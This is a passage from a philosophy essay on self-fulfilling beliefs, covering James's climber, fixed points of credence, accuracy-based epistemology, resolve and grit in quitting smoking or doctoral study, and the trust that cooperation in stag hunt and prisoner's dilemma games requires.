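Magnus changes the leap by adding a 10% chance that something such as a freak gust of wind ruins the jump, so that f(x) = 0.9x. The only fixed point is now 0. A climber who begins certain of success calculates that his chance is 0.9 and lowers his credence to 0.9, which lowers his chance to 0.81, and so on. After ten such corrections his credence is about 0.35 and still falling. If he had remained certain, he would have had a 90% chance of survival. Magnus uses the case against Aikin and Talisse, who want a reflective climber's beliefs to fit the facts. He argues that their standard requires this climber to believe that he will die, and that this belief ensures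 his death. Magnus thinks it better for the climber to remain certain and probably live, even though his credence is then 0.1 too high.

The fixed point falls to 0 because this climber has no chance if he has no hope. If f(x) = a + bx, with b less than 1, the fixed point is a/(1 − b). Suppose a despairing climber still got across one time in ten, and one certain of success nine times in ten. Then f(x) would be 0.1 + 0.8x and the fixed point would be 0.5. The climber would no longer have to expect death, but Magnus would still have a strong point, because keeping his credence in line with his chance would lower the climber's chance of survival from 90% to 50%.

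The conflict is much smaller when belief matters less. Suppose, in an invented example, that a woman about to take her driving test would pass half the time if she were sure of failing and 80% of the time if she were sure of passing, with her chance rising evenly in between. Then f(x) = 0.5 + 0.3x, and the fixed point is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Repeated corrections move her confidence toward this value from either extreme. It goes to 0.80, 0.74 and 0.72 if she starts out sure of passing, and to 0.50, 0.65 and 0.70 if she starts out sure of failing.

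So she can be fairly confident, with a credence of 0.71, and her chance will match her confidence. If she becomes certain, her chance rises only to 0.80, so she is overconfident by 0.20. Compared with complete hopelessness, a credence of 0.71 raises her chance by 21 percentage points, and certainty adds only another 9.

Her answer also depends on how much she thinks confidence can improve her chance, a factual question that experiments can help settle. If confidence could add at most 0.1 to her chance instead of 0.3, the fixed point would be about 0.56. If she thought it equally likely that confidence adds up to 0.3 or nothing at all, she would have to use the average, 0.15, and arrive at 0.59. A person who overestimates the power of her own confidence will be overconfident even if her arithmetic is correct.

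### When more than one belief would be stable

In *Leaps of Knowledge*, Reisner uses a guessing game to ask how anyone could reach a fixed point by reasoning. A volunteer is attached to a flawless mind-reading machine with a screen that will show a number in twenty seconds. If she expects n, it will show n/2 + 1, and if she has no expectation, it will show 16. She knows all of this. If she expects 100, she sees that the number will be 51, but expecting 51 would make it 26.5, and so on. Each step takes her closer to 2, the only expectation she can keep, but she never reaches it. If she gets tired and stops having an opinion, the number will be 16, and when she notices this she starts again with 9 and then 5.5.

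It is not obvious that she has evidence for 2. Like the demon's promise about the coin, the rules guarantee only that she would be right if she expected 2. Reisner mentions a more generous view, on which she has evidence for a belief if the facts imply that any other belief would be false. On that view she has evidence for 2.

In the second version of the game, the formula for negative numbers is n/2 − 1, so there are two fixed points, 2 and −2. Even the generous view does not help the volunteer here, because neither number is the only one she could be right about. Reisner compares her to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay. She would do better if she could simply choose a belief. Whether people can do this is, he thinks, an empirical question. But he claims that the ability would fit with the idea that belief aims at truth, because the volunteer would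 choose only between beliefs she knows would be true if she held them. He calls this a "leap of knowledge", in contrast to a leap of faith, where the evidence is indecisive.

Like Antill, Reisner requires the belief to bring about its own truth. Suppose a man always predicts his own behaviour correctly. He knows that if he believes he will drop an anvil on his foot, he will drop it, but this gives him no reason to believe it, because the belief doesn't cause the drop. Reisner also considers offering the volunteer a prize for expecting −2. He thinks that if she can choose what to expect, she could reasonably go for the prize, since her belief would be no less true. This gives practical benefits a small role, as a way to break ties between beliefs that would be equally true.

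Degrees of belief can have the same structure. Suppose a singer's auditions usually go badly when she has little confidence and well when she has a lot, and that changes in confidence matter most in the middle of the range. The graph of f is then S-shaped. One illustrative curve is f(x) = 0.1 + 0.8(3x² − 2x³), which rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and has fixed points at about 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85.

The singer's credence could settle at 0.15 or 0.85, but it is unlikely to stay at 0.5. If her credence is 0.6, her chance is about 0.62, so she keeps revising upward until she nears 0.85. If her credence is 0.4, her chance is about 0.38, and she slides toward 0.15. So half-hearted encouragement is useless to a pessimistic singer who judges her chances well. If a friend raises her credence from 0.15 to 0.4, the effect will wear off as she thinks it over. If the friend raises it to 0.6, further thought will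 bring both her credence and her chance up to 0.85.

Reisner's argument only partly applies to her. A credence of 0.85 would match her chance of success, just as a credence of 0.15 would, so she could raise her credence without ending up overconfident. But she would know only that her confidence matched her chance, not that she would succeed. And if her credence is already 0.15, she has evidence that she will probably fail, whereas the volunteer had no evidence for either number.

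Reisner treats this kind of move separately, using the example of Robert, who learns that he has a rare illness. Patients who believe they will recover always do, and those who believe they won't, or have no opinion, never do. Robert has no opinion, so he concludes that he won't recover, reasoning like the undecided woman at the billionaire's door. Believing that he will recover would be just as stable and true. But to adopt that belief, he would have to override evidence he already has, which concedes more to practical benefit than breaking a tie does. Reisner is not sure that the aim of truth rules this out, since Robert would exchange one true belief for another.

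### Accuracy as the goal of belief

If the point of a belief is to be accurate, the best credence might seem to be whichever one will turn out most accurate. Epistemic decision theory develops this idea by treating credences as options and their accuracy as the payoff. Its methods come from theories of practical choice, which differ over how to treat options that affect the outcome. The simplest theory, from the statistician Leonard Savage, weights outcomes by the person's present credences and leaves out any effect of her choice. Konek and Levinstein give the example of a hungry man who ignores such an effect. Every evening he reasons that he will either eat heartily or go hungry, and that either way he will save gas by leaving the oven off. Evidential decision theory avoids this mistake by evaluating each option on the assumption that one takes it, while causal decision theory evaluates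 it by what taking it would bring about.

These two theories agree about Leap, because Bob's confidence is both a sign of his success and a cause of it. Both favour a credence of 0 or 1, where he can expect no error, over anything in between. Carr thinks this is wrong and argues against it with a case in which a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can. Suppose you previously thought you would have an even chance if something like this were true. Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, requires you to adopt the credence you had on the assumption that the new information was true. Your credence should then be 0.5, which both accuracy theories forbid.

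Carr gives three arguments that the evidence allows such a middling credence. First, you might have good evidence, from experience or even brain scans, that you tend to stay uncertain in these situations. Second, the teacher's information is perfectly balanced between success and failure, so a balanced credence should at least be permissible. Third, it would be odd if the same evidence supported both complete confidence and complete despair but nothing in between.

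The driving test shows that the accuracy theories can also favour mild overconfidence. For any f, the expected squared error is the sum of two parts:

f(x)(1 − f(x)) + (x − f(x))².

The first part is large when the result is hard to predict, and the second is large when credence and chance are far apart. A fixed point removes only the second part. At 0.71 the candidate's credence matches her chance of passing, but her expected error is about 0.204 because the result is still hard to predict. At 0.875 her credence is too high by about 0.11, but she is more likely to pass, and her expected error falls to about 0.194. Complete certainty gives an expected error of 0.200, which is also slightly lower than at the fixed point. If she wanted only accuracy, she should talk herself into a credence that she knows is too high.

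| Case | f(x) | Fixed points | Credence with least expected error | Chance at full confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | x | every credence | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Promotion | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leap with a 10% risk of mishap | 0.9x | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Driving test | 0.5 + 0.3x | 0.71 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| Audition | 0.1 + 0.8(3x² − 2x³) | 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 | 0.03 or 0.97 | 0.90 |

### The bribe in the garden

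Greaves's most troubling case for these theories is Imps. Emily is in a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each may come out to play. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out with chance 1 − 0.5x. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 0.5, which gives a total squared error of 2.5. If she instead has a credence of 0 that the first child is there, all ten are certain to come out. She can then be exactly right about the ten and wrong only about the first child, for a total squared error of 1.

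So a rule of maximising accuracy seems to require Emily to deny what is in front of her. Greaves thought that any plausible theory with accuracy as its only goal would approve of this bribe, and so could not capture what people ordinarily mean by rational belief. The case is also a problem for James's defenders. If people may adopt a belief because of the good it does, and having true beliefs is a good, it is hard to see why Emily should not be allowed to adopt hers.

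Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, deny that taking the bribe makes Emily more accurate overall, because it also commits her to many other falsehoods, such as that the first child is absent and the second is playing outside. Squared error supports them if every proposition about which of the eleven children are outside counts equally. Emily's average error is 0.5 if she takes the bribe, since she is then certain of a completely wrong picture of the garden, and just under 0.25 if she believes her eyes. Konek and Levinstein grant that the bribe improves accuracy on only some measures, but they think that for any measure one can design a bribe that does. Counting the extra falsehoods does not help with Leap. Bob's certainty that he will land brings no falsehoods with it, so being 60% confident would still violate a rule of maximising accuracy.

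Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves's argument confuses the act of adopting a credence with the state of having it. An act is good if it changes the world for the better, while a state of belief is good if it fits the world, as the detective's record in Anscombe's example has to fit the shopping. They imagine God believing that there is light when there is none, and thereby causing light. The belief is accurate once the light appears, but causing the light does not make it a good belief. If Emily cared only about accuracy, taking the bribe would be her best act, but it would leave her in an irrational state, because she can see the child and would have to admit that a credence of 1 fits the facts better than her own.

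Konek and Levinstein conclude that a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers another credal state to her own, or if her evidence means she should. That evidence includes what her credence is and how it affects the world. When a belief affects only its own truth, this rule allows exactly the fixed points, which are the credences that equal the chance they produce. Once the driving candidate's credence x has set her chance at f(x), the credence with the least expected error is f(x), so she can be content with x only if x = f(x). Bob may have any credence, Alice must have 1/2, and the driving candidate must have 0.71. Magnus's climber must expect to die, which may be a correct verdict about his beliefs but is terrible advice. Konek and Levinstein accept that their rule only identifies the states people would be wrong to occupy and is not a guide to what to do.

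In a harsher version of Promotion, the boss is sure to promote Alice if her credence is below 1/2 and sure not to if it is 1/2 or higher. Whatever she believes, she ought to believe something else. If the chance of promotion were a continuous function of her credence, there would be a fixed point, a credence equal to the chance it produces, but here the chance drops from 1 to 0 at 1/2. Konek and Levinstein reply that practical choice has similar traps. They describe a machine with two buttons that detects which one a woman prefers. The button she prefers pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, one pays $10 and the other nothing. She chooses badly whatever her preferences, and they blame the machine, not the theory of choice.

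### Whether a fixed point is enough

Carr doubts that distinguishing acts from states can rescue the idea that belief aims at accuracy. Joyce had proposed a similar distinction, using the analogy of a pill that is worth taking even though it will make a person choose irrationally later. The distinction might help when a good act leads to a bad state. But there is nothing wrong with being certain that you will do a handstand if your certainty guarantees it. The only possible complaint is that you became certain without evidence, and a rule of maximising accuracy recommended that step.

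Carr also questions what the usual calculations in this field measure. You know if you become certain of doing the handstand, your credence will be perfectly accurate. But if your present credence is 0.5, the standard formula gives certainty a mediocre score, because it averages in the possibility that you are certain and fail, which cannot happen. The formula scores a credence as if holding it had no effect on the world. Carr still prefers the formula because it agrees with conditionalization, but concludes that its defenders can no longer justify it by saying it brings people closer to the truth.

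Konek and Levinstein answer this sort of worry by comparing two ways of choosing a partner's birthday present. One is to buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks, and the other is to find out what she already wants. The pill might produce the better match, but it is the wrong way to get one. The comparison works well for Emily, because there is a visible child for her to be right about, but it is less helpful for Bob, because no chance is settled until he forms a credence. Konek and Levinstein allow him any credence, so they also have no objection if he goes from 0.5 to certainty for no reason.

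Another of Carr's cases suggests that a fixed point may have little to do with evidence. Suppose that your chance of success will always be 0.5 higher or lower than your credence, unless your credence is 0.79, in which case your chance will also be 0.79. By Konek and Levinstein's standard, 0.79 is the only rational credence. Carr replies that your evidence does not support success to degree 0.79. The evidence supports keeping that credence but does not lead you to it. If you started at 0.78, your chance would be 0.28, and correcting your credence to 0.28 would raise your chance to 0.78. The driving candidate avoids this problem, because ordinary corrections bring her close to 0.71 wherever she starts, and she never has to believe anything in advance of her evidence.

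## Resolve and wishful thinking

A woman who has smoked for twenty years decides to quit. She knows that most people who make this decision go back to smoking, and she has no reason to think she is different. If she tells her husband "I'm going to quit", she is saying something about the future that her evidence doesn't support. If she tells him "I'm going to quit, but I probably won't", he may wonder whether she has decided anything.

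Looking for a fixed point, a credence equal to the chance of success it produces, gives her little comfort. Suppose, for illustration, that smokers who are sure they will fail quit one time in ten, those who are sure they will succeed quit three times in ten, and the chance rises evenly in between. Complete confidence would triple her chance, but the only fixed point is 0.125, which would require her to expect to fail.

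Marušić, in *Belief and Difficult Action*, holds that a decision is serious only if the person believes she will carry it out, and that a promise is sincere only if she believes she will keep it. Ziska (2015), in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, gives the reasons for these conditions. People often promise by saying "I will do it, I promise", and nobody can sincerely say "I will do it" without believing it. A decision is supposed to settle what one will do, and someone who doesn't believe she will carry out her decision has left the matter open.

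Ziska thinks both conditions are too strict. A couple may know how many marriages end in divorce and still exchange vows honestly, as long as each means to keep them and thinks that is possible. Neither misleads the other about the odds. If this is right, the smoker can be serious about quitting without believing she will. She may still want to know whether she is allowed to believe it, especially if believing it would help her quit.

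### Intending and expecting to succeed

The British philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1971 that nobody really intends to do something without believing that she will do it. In his example, a man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday and then mentions that he may be in prison by Tuesday evening. In Grice's view, the man should have said that he would go if he was not in prison. Grice also thought the belief needs ordinary evidence, chiefly that what the person sets her mind on tends to happen. A smoker who has already failed five times to quit doesn't have this evidence, so on this view she can intend only to try.

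Ziska discusses two counterexamples from the American philosopher Michael Bratman. A man intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but he knows that once he is on his bike he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and may ride straight past. Another intends to carry out a rescue that takes a series of difficult steps, but he doubts it will work. Neither believes he will succeed, and neither believes he will fail, but their intentions seem sound.

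Grice's defenders can reply with an idea from the philosopher Richard Holton. Someone who intends one thing while keeping alternatives ready for the same purpose has only a partial intention, and perhaps only full intentions require belief. This reply works for the cyclist if he plans to order the book should he forget to stop. It works less well for the rescuer, who may have no other plan. Ziska adds that the reply doesn't explain why anyone should form a full intention when a partial one is possible.

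David Velleman, another American philosopher, put the belief before the evidence, reversing Grice's order. On his account, an intention is a belief about what one is going to do. Such beliefs tend to come true, he argued, because people want their actions to make sense to them and so do what they expect to do. Someone choosing between tea and coffee would be right whichever she expected to drink, so her evidence doesn't require her to expect either one. Velleman called this "epistemic freedom". He distinguished accepting a conclusion to reflect the truth from accepting it to create the truth, and he placed intentions in the second group.

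The philosopher Rae Langton objected that this makes every intention a leap of faith, because the person has no adequate evidence when she forms it. Antill's distinction between acquiring a true belief and believing what is true also counts against the view. Velleman can answer Langton that the leap is safe, because as soon as the woman expects to drink coffee, she has excellent evidence that she will. That seems right about coffee, but the smoker may be sure tonight that she will not be smoking in a year and still be wrong. Epistemic freedom covers actions that reliably follow from expecting them, and people rarely need resolve to do those.

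### Whether success is up to the person

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, compare two uncertainties facing a would-be marathon runner. She has an 80% chance of winning a starting place in a lottery. If she gets one, and nothing outside her control interferes, she has an 80% chance of running the race. The odds are the same, but she has to plan for either lottery result because she cannot decide to win. She can decide to run, and it would be absurd to make that decision conditional on whether she will run. Marušić and Schwenkler conclude that when something is up to a person, she settles whether it will happen by asking whether it is worth doing, without needing evidence that she will do it.

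The runner should still pay attention to how many people drop out. The dropout rate is evidence of how hard the race is, and it may give her a reason to join a training group, to stop playing basketball until the race is over, or not to enter at all. But she should not use it to forecast her own behaviour. Marušić and Schwenkler argue that if she did, she would have to say something like "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't", and her view of the future would be incoherent.

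In the 3:16 AM interview *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić distinguishes difficult actions from impossible ones. Impossible actions are not up to us, but resisting a strong temptation is, because someone who gives in to it is still choosing. On this view, the smoker's bad odds come mostly from her own future choices, so she may believe that she will quit.

Marušić and Schwenkler concede, however, that a 20% chance of failure prevents the runner from knowing that she will run. They compare her to someone who does a long calculation correctly but doesn't know that her answer is right, because she has evidence that she often makes mistakes. The runner may likewise believe that she will run but may not claim to know it. This concession makes the theory easier to accept but less useful to anyone who hoped to be certain.

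A reviewer of Marušić's book on the subject raised a harder problem about precautions that require a sacrifice. A gambler might admit that quitting will be difficult but keep visiting the casino because his friends are there and he is prepared to make the extra effort. If he may consider only how hard quitting will be, his choice looks reasonable. But it is foolish because he will probably fail, and to see that he has to predict his own behavior. Marušić answers that staying away would make quitting easier, which is already a reason to stay away. He also grants that people sometimes have to look at themselves as an observer would. He needs this second point because a small gain in ease would not justify giving up one's friends or paying for residential treatment, whereas a large drop in the chance of relapse might.

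### Grit and the doctoral student

Marušić counts an action as up to someone if she will not fail at it as long as she tries and keeps trying. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, reply that people who take on hard projects usually can't tell whether this is true of them. Their example is a student starting a doctorate. She did very well as an undergraduate and has full funding, but has never attempted anything so demanding, and many students leave her programme without finishing. She has to ask herself whether continued effort will be enough, and being unsure of the answer would not make her insincere.

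Morton and Paul think that grit, the ability to persevere with something difficult, depends partly on how people treat discouraging evidence. A person who gives up after several rejections has often done so because she has concluded that she will fail, not because she has run out of willpower. A gritty person needs stronger evidence to reach that conclusion. If a student who has not chosen a subject gets a terrible grade on an English paper, that may be enough to rule out English, since physics and politics are just as good. But once she has committed to physics, one bad exam should not make her think she can't do it.

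The student should still treat the exam as information about how well she is studying, change her methods, and remember the result. If bad results pile up, her confidence will eventually fall sharply. Morton and Paul defend the higher threshold by appealing to permissivism. Evidence about a distant goal is usually inconclusive, and reasonable people can differ over how much it should change their minds. They argue that a person may have, among the reasonable standards, one that protects her from giving up too soon. She never concludes that a belief is true because it would be useful, since usefulness is only a reason for having one standard of evidence instead of another.

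The theory also limits when resolve can justify optimism. An adult who has often tried and always failed to run a mile in under ten minutes cannot become entitled to optimism by resolving to be a world-class runner, because the higher threshold applies only to new evidence and his old evidence was already overwhelming. Circumstances also matter. A student with little money might lose her funding and have to leave college if she stays in a course and fails it, so she may do better to remain alert to signs of failure even after she has committed herself.

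In *No Grit without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) answers with the example of a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine. His chance of a jackpot may be about the same as a graduate student's chance of getting a paper into a leading journal. Both persist after many failures, but only the student seems reasonable. Marušić says this is because her efforts affect the outcome and the gambler's do not. She can rewrite a rejected paper, while he can only put in another coin. Commitment can't explain the difference, since the gambler is committed too.

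Morton and Paul could reply, fairly convincingly, that their higher threshold helps only when the evidence is inconclusive, and the evidence about a slot machine's odds is conclusive. Marušić's other two criticisms are more troublesome. One concerns a person who thinks her chances in physics are very poor, commits herself to physics anyway, and then rates her chances more highly. That would be irrational, and Morton and Paul rule it out by saying that commitment doesn't change the meaning of evidence she already has. But then, Marušić points out, the less she looked into her chances beforehand, the more room she has for grit afterwards, which would put careful people at a disadvantage.

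His remaining criticism is that the student's true reason for confidence would not answer a guidance counsellor who asks why she will succeed where many others have failed. She is confident because she has committed herself and therefore uses a more demanding standard, which has no bearing on whether she will succeed. Morton and Paul deny that an observer's standard is any better than hers, so she could at least answer that the evidence is open to more than one reading. Even the careful person gets much of her evidence about a long project only after starting it, because nobody can find out beforehand exactly how hard it will be for her. That reduces the advantage of ignorance without removing it.

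### Believing without raising one's credence

Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, avoid some of these difficulties by leaving credences unchanged. They imagine two football fans, Liam and Noel, whose statistical model gives Manchester City a 90% chance of beating Norwich City. Both have a credence of 0.9 that City will win. Liam also believes outright that City will win, while Noel, who is more worried about being wrong, suspends judgment. Quanbeck and Worsnip think neither has made a mistake. Like Jackson, they let practical and moral considerations settle which of the permitted attitudes a person ought to have.

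They apply this to a friend who is beginning a doctorate in a field where about one student in four doesn't finish. She is average in every relevant way, so her chance of finishing is about 0.75. Someone who suspends judgment about whether she will finish may wrong her by doubting her commitment. Since the evidence permits believing that she will finish, one ought to believe it. The same reasoning would let the student believe it of herself without exaggerating the odds.

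The usual objection is that people cannot believe things for practical reasons. Nobody could come to believe that two and two make five because of an offer of a million dollars. Quanbeck and Worsnip reply that this example involves a belief with obviously inadequate support. Things are different when a person thinks that her evidence allows her either to make up her mind or to keep the question open. In another of their cases, a woman smells wine on the sleeve of her husband, who has been sober for eight months. She can choose to look into it further before concluding that he has been drinking. (A colleague had spilled a glass on him.)

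This is the most cautious of the accounts, and it does not cover the smoker. Quanbeck and Worsnip are inclined to say that nobody may believe a proposition if their credence in it is 0.5 or less, and even full confidence raises the smoker's chance of success only to 0.3. It is also unclear how much their kind of belief would help James's climber. If his legs tremble because he puts his chance of landing at 0.6, they may keep trembling after he decides to believe outright that he will land.

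### Where wishful thinking begins

Wanting something to be true plays some part in all these cases. The smoker would hardly resolve to quit if she didn't want to. Her belief that she will quit becomes wishful when her desire makes her more confident than her evidence and the belief's own effect on her chances can justify. The disputes over resolve suggest four ways to check for this.

One test is whether the fact depends on the belief at all. Beliefs about the slot machine and Clifford's ship fail it. Many goals have to be broken into parts before anyone can apply the test. For example, a doctoral student's confidence may affect whether she finishes her thesis, but not how many universities will be hiring when she does.

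If the belief does have an effect, the effect must be large enough to justify the smoker's confidence. Her confidence might really triple her chance of quitting, from 0.1 to 0.3, but that is still a small chance, and if she became certain that she would quit, she would be overconfident by 0.7. Had confidence raised her chance from 0.6 to 0.8, Quanbeck and Worsnip could allow her to believe outright that she would quit, though certainty would still be too much. People who defend optimism by showing that it helps also need to show how much it helps and how likely the person is to succeed as a result.

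The belief may also be unnecessary if effort alone would do. Morton and Paul doubt that self-fulfilling belief contributes much to grit, because believing in success is rarely enough to produce it. They grant that confidence is most of what a public speaker needs. In most pursuits, though, success comes more directly from practice, compromise and sacrifice, and an overconfident person is less likely to see that she needs them. If a doubter who worked just as hard would do just as well, the success is due to the work, and the believer can't use it to justify her belief.

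Morton and Paul nevertheless think that some confidence is necessary over the long run, because a person who expects to fail has good reason to do something else. They reject the suggestion that she could keep her expectations low and act as if she would succeed, which they compare to climbing a two-storey ladder on the assumption that it is sound while believing that it isn't. They accept that hope may be enough for people without good alternatives, such as those facing a serious illness. The smoker seems closer to these people than to the doctoral student. Another attempt means a few unpleasant weeks and could add years to her life, so it makes sense even if her chance of success is one in eight. She can work hard at quitting without believing she will manage it. The student's expectations matter much more, because she is spending years that she could have spent on a different career.

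The final test is whether later evidence could still change the belief. A gritty student may stay just as confident after one bad result, or even three. But if no number of bad results would lower her confidence, her grit has become what Morton and Paul call delusive optimism, which they rule out even where it would benefit her. Marušić has more trouble with this test because he doesn't let evidence of failure count as a forecast. He can say that repeated failure may show that the goal was never up to the person, or that it isn't worth what it takes to achieve, and that either discovery would be a reason to stop. But a smoker who has failed to quit twenty times could accept every failure as proof that quitting is difficult and still feel as sure as ever about the next attempt.

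### Whether to leap or wait for rescue

James gave his climber no choice except to leap or die. Suppose the climber can also stay on the ledge and wait for a rescue party, which has a 0.7 chance of saving him. A confident leap has a 0.6 chance of success, and a doubtful leap has a 0.4 chance. Confidence would save twenty more of every hundred climbers who leapt, but he should still wait, because waiting gives him a better chance than even a confident leap.

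A climber who follows James's advice too early will make the wrong choice. If he makes himself certain that he will land before he compares his options, he will be comparing certain survival with a 0.7 chance of rescue. He will jump, with a 0.6 chance of survival. His confidence made the leap more likely to succeed, as James said it would, but it also kept him from seeing that waiting was safer. Among a hundred climbers who reasoned this way, about ten more would die than if they had all waited.

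Now suppose the weather is closing in and the chance of rescue falls to 0.5. Leaping is then the right choice, since a confident leap has a 0.6 chance of success. But a doubtful climber can go wrong here too. If he judges the leap by his present state of mind, he will put his chance of success at 0.4, below the chance of rescue, and stay on the ledge. In both versions, he needs to know the chance of success given confidence, and how confident he feels while choosing does not measure that chance.

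This assumes that he can become confident once he has chosen. If he can't count on that, and the probability that he becomes confident is q, his chance of landing the leap is 0.4 + 0.2q, which is better than a 0.5 chance of rescue only if q is more than one half. His confidence will also have to exceed his chance of landing, as it did in Magnus's leap with a risk of wind, unless he can steady himself without expecting to land.

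The climber should therefore compare his options while he is still willing to think about the odds, and work on his confidence afterwards. Likewise, Morton and Paul's physics student is quick to take discouragement seriously while she is choosing a subject and slow to do so after she has chosen. Marušić describes a failure of resolve as a shift from asking what to do to asking "what are my chances?" Avoiding that shift is good advice for a climber who has begun his run, but bad advice for one who is still deciding whether to run.

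### Crowdfunding and bets

If the climber could steady himself without expecting to land, he would not need to be overconfident. Anna Salamon, who teaches reasoning skills at workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality, described something like this in 2024. In an early test session, she had asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She was hoping for predictions, but they wrote things like "the environment" and "kindness". She first thought they were confused, but later decided they had been doing something sensible. In her account, beliefs are like bets on outcomes that the belief doesn't affect, while "believing in" something is more like backing a crowdfunding campaign. A backer puts resources into a project because she thinks doing so will have good results, and her support helps decide whether the project goes ahead.

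Salamon gives the example of a difficult email that she aims to finish in three hours. She uses the target to decide how long to spend on each sentence, and it remains useful even though she predicts that the email will take longer. She says she learned to keep targets and predictions apart by playing difficult games for about twenty hours, trying as hard as she could to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't. This is one person's report about herself, but if other people can learn to do the same, many people who think they need to be confident only need to commit themselves.

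She also distinguishes this kind of commitment from deception by asking whether a statement would still persuade people who could see exactly how the speaker arrived at it. Suppose the head of a small company talks up its future to investors and staff. An inflated forecast would no longer persuade them once they saw how he had produced it, but they could still be persuaded to join him in a plan that he is visibly putting his own effort into.

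One reader responded that "believing in" a project is just a belief that the project is worth investing in, combined with a public declaration of support. That may be true, but it would not undermine Salamon's main advice to keep predictions separate from "believing in". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, has a stricter rule: "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else." He adds that someone who needs a good thing to happen should use a plan for that.

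For the smoker, the two pieces of advice are nearly the same. She can estimate her chance of quitting at one in eight, throw away her cigarettes, tell her friends she has quit and ask them to hold her to it. Yudkowsky would call this a plan, and Salamon would say that she believes in quitting. The climber who has decided to leap is in a different position if only a real expectation of landing will steady his legs. Yudkowsky's rule would then lower his chance of survival, and Salamon's kind of commitment would not raise it. If he can jump with full effort while thinking he may well fall, as Salamon did in her games, he can follow either of them without lowering his chance of survival.

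## How expecting cooperation can produce it

The climber on the ledge has to manage only his own nerves, but a passenger in James's train example also has to consider the other passengers. Each passenger is brave enough to fight the robbers if the others will fight too. Whether he should fight therefore depends on what the others will do, which depends partly on what they expect him to do.

Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only his own choice. The robbery in the carriage has two. If everyone resists, the robbers lose, and no passenger would have done better by staying in his seat. If nobody resists, a passenger who stood up alone would be shot. Passengers therefore resist if they expect the others to and sit still if they don't, and in both cases their expectation proves correct.

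James's story works only if each passenger wants to join a fight that the others have joined, an assumption he did not spell out. A passenger might want to join because he would be ashamed not to, or because each extra person makes it less likely that anyone gets shot. Without such a motive, trust in the others can be a reason to stay seated. In a carriage of forty, thirty-nine passengers can overpower a few robbers without the fortieth, who could keep his wallet and avoid injury by sitting still.

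### How much trust a stag hunt takes

With that assumption, the robbery is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if the others cooperate but leaves a player worse off if they do not. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about a hunter who leaves his post in a deer hunt to chase a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) gives a two-person version. A hunter who hunts hare gets a payoff of 3, whatever the other does. Two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

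Let p be a hunter's credence that her partner will hunt stag. Her expected payoff from hunting stag is 4p + 0(1 − p), or 4p, which is more than the 3 she would get from hunting hare only if p is greater than 3/4. If she thinks her partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, she should hunt hare, although both would be better off if they hunted stag together. Skyrms concludes that hunting stag takes "a measure of trust".

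The threshold depends on how much she would lose from each of two mistakes. If she wrongly trusts her partner, she loses the 3 she would have had from the hare. If she wrongly doubts her partner, she loses only 1, the difference between 4 and 3. The first loss is three times the second, so she needs odds of better than three to one that her partner will cooperate.

A safeguard can change this without changing anyone's character. Suppose the village compensates deserted stag hunters, so that a lone one gets 2 instead of 0. Her expected payoff from hunting stag is now 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, which exceeds 3 when p is greater than 1/2. If her partner has the same protection, his threshold falls too, which gives her more reason to expect him to hunt stag. In general, if a lone stag hunter gets s, the threshold is (3 − s)/(4 − s). When s reaches 3, the threshold is 0 and she no longer needs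 to trust her partner.

Larger groups need more trust. The philosopher David Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand cannot. Suppose that a hunt with the original payoffs fails unless all ten hunters take part, and that each hunter chooses independently. A hunter then has to be about 97% sure that each of the other nine will take part. With a thousand hunters, she would have to be about 99.97% sure of each. James's passengers have an easier task because they can win even if a few stay seated, but this also makes each of them more tempted to stay seated.

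People can also trust each other a good deal and still fail to cooperate. If both hunters have a credence of 0.7 that the other will hunt stag, both hunt hare, so the actual chance that either would hunt stag was 0. If both have a credence of 0.8, both hunt stag, and the chance was 1. A moderate credence that both share is therefore always inaccurate, except at exactly 3/4, where a hunter is indifferent. The stable fixed points are complete trust and complete distrust.

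Skyrms points out that rational choice theory explains what hunters should do given their beliefs, but not how a group of hare hunters could come to believe something else about one another. In models where successful habits spread, hare hunters do best when nearly everyone hunts hare, so the few who try for stag give up. Random experiments occasionally switch a whole population to hunting stag, but they also switch it back, and if they are rare, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

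Cooperation is more likely to spread if hunters can choose their partners. In a model by Skyrms and Robin Pemantle, hunters return more often to partners with whom they have done well, so stag hunters come to hunt mostly with each other. If hunters also copy whoever is doing best, the hare hunters gradually switch to stag, as long as hunters change partners faster than they change habits. This may explain how trust starts among colleagues or neighbours, but it hardly applies to passengers who met an hour ago and cannot leave the carriage.

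### The prisoner's dilemma

In a stag hunt, a player who is sure of her partner wants to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma she does not. Using Skyrms's payoffs, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. With p as her credence that the other player will cooperate, her expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
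defect: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p.

Defecting is better by 1 whatever the value of p, because more trust raises the payoffs from cooperating and defecting equally. So in a single round, no belief about the other player's move makes cooperating the better choice.

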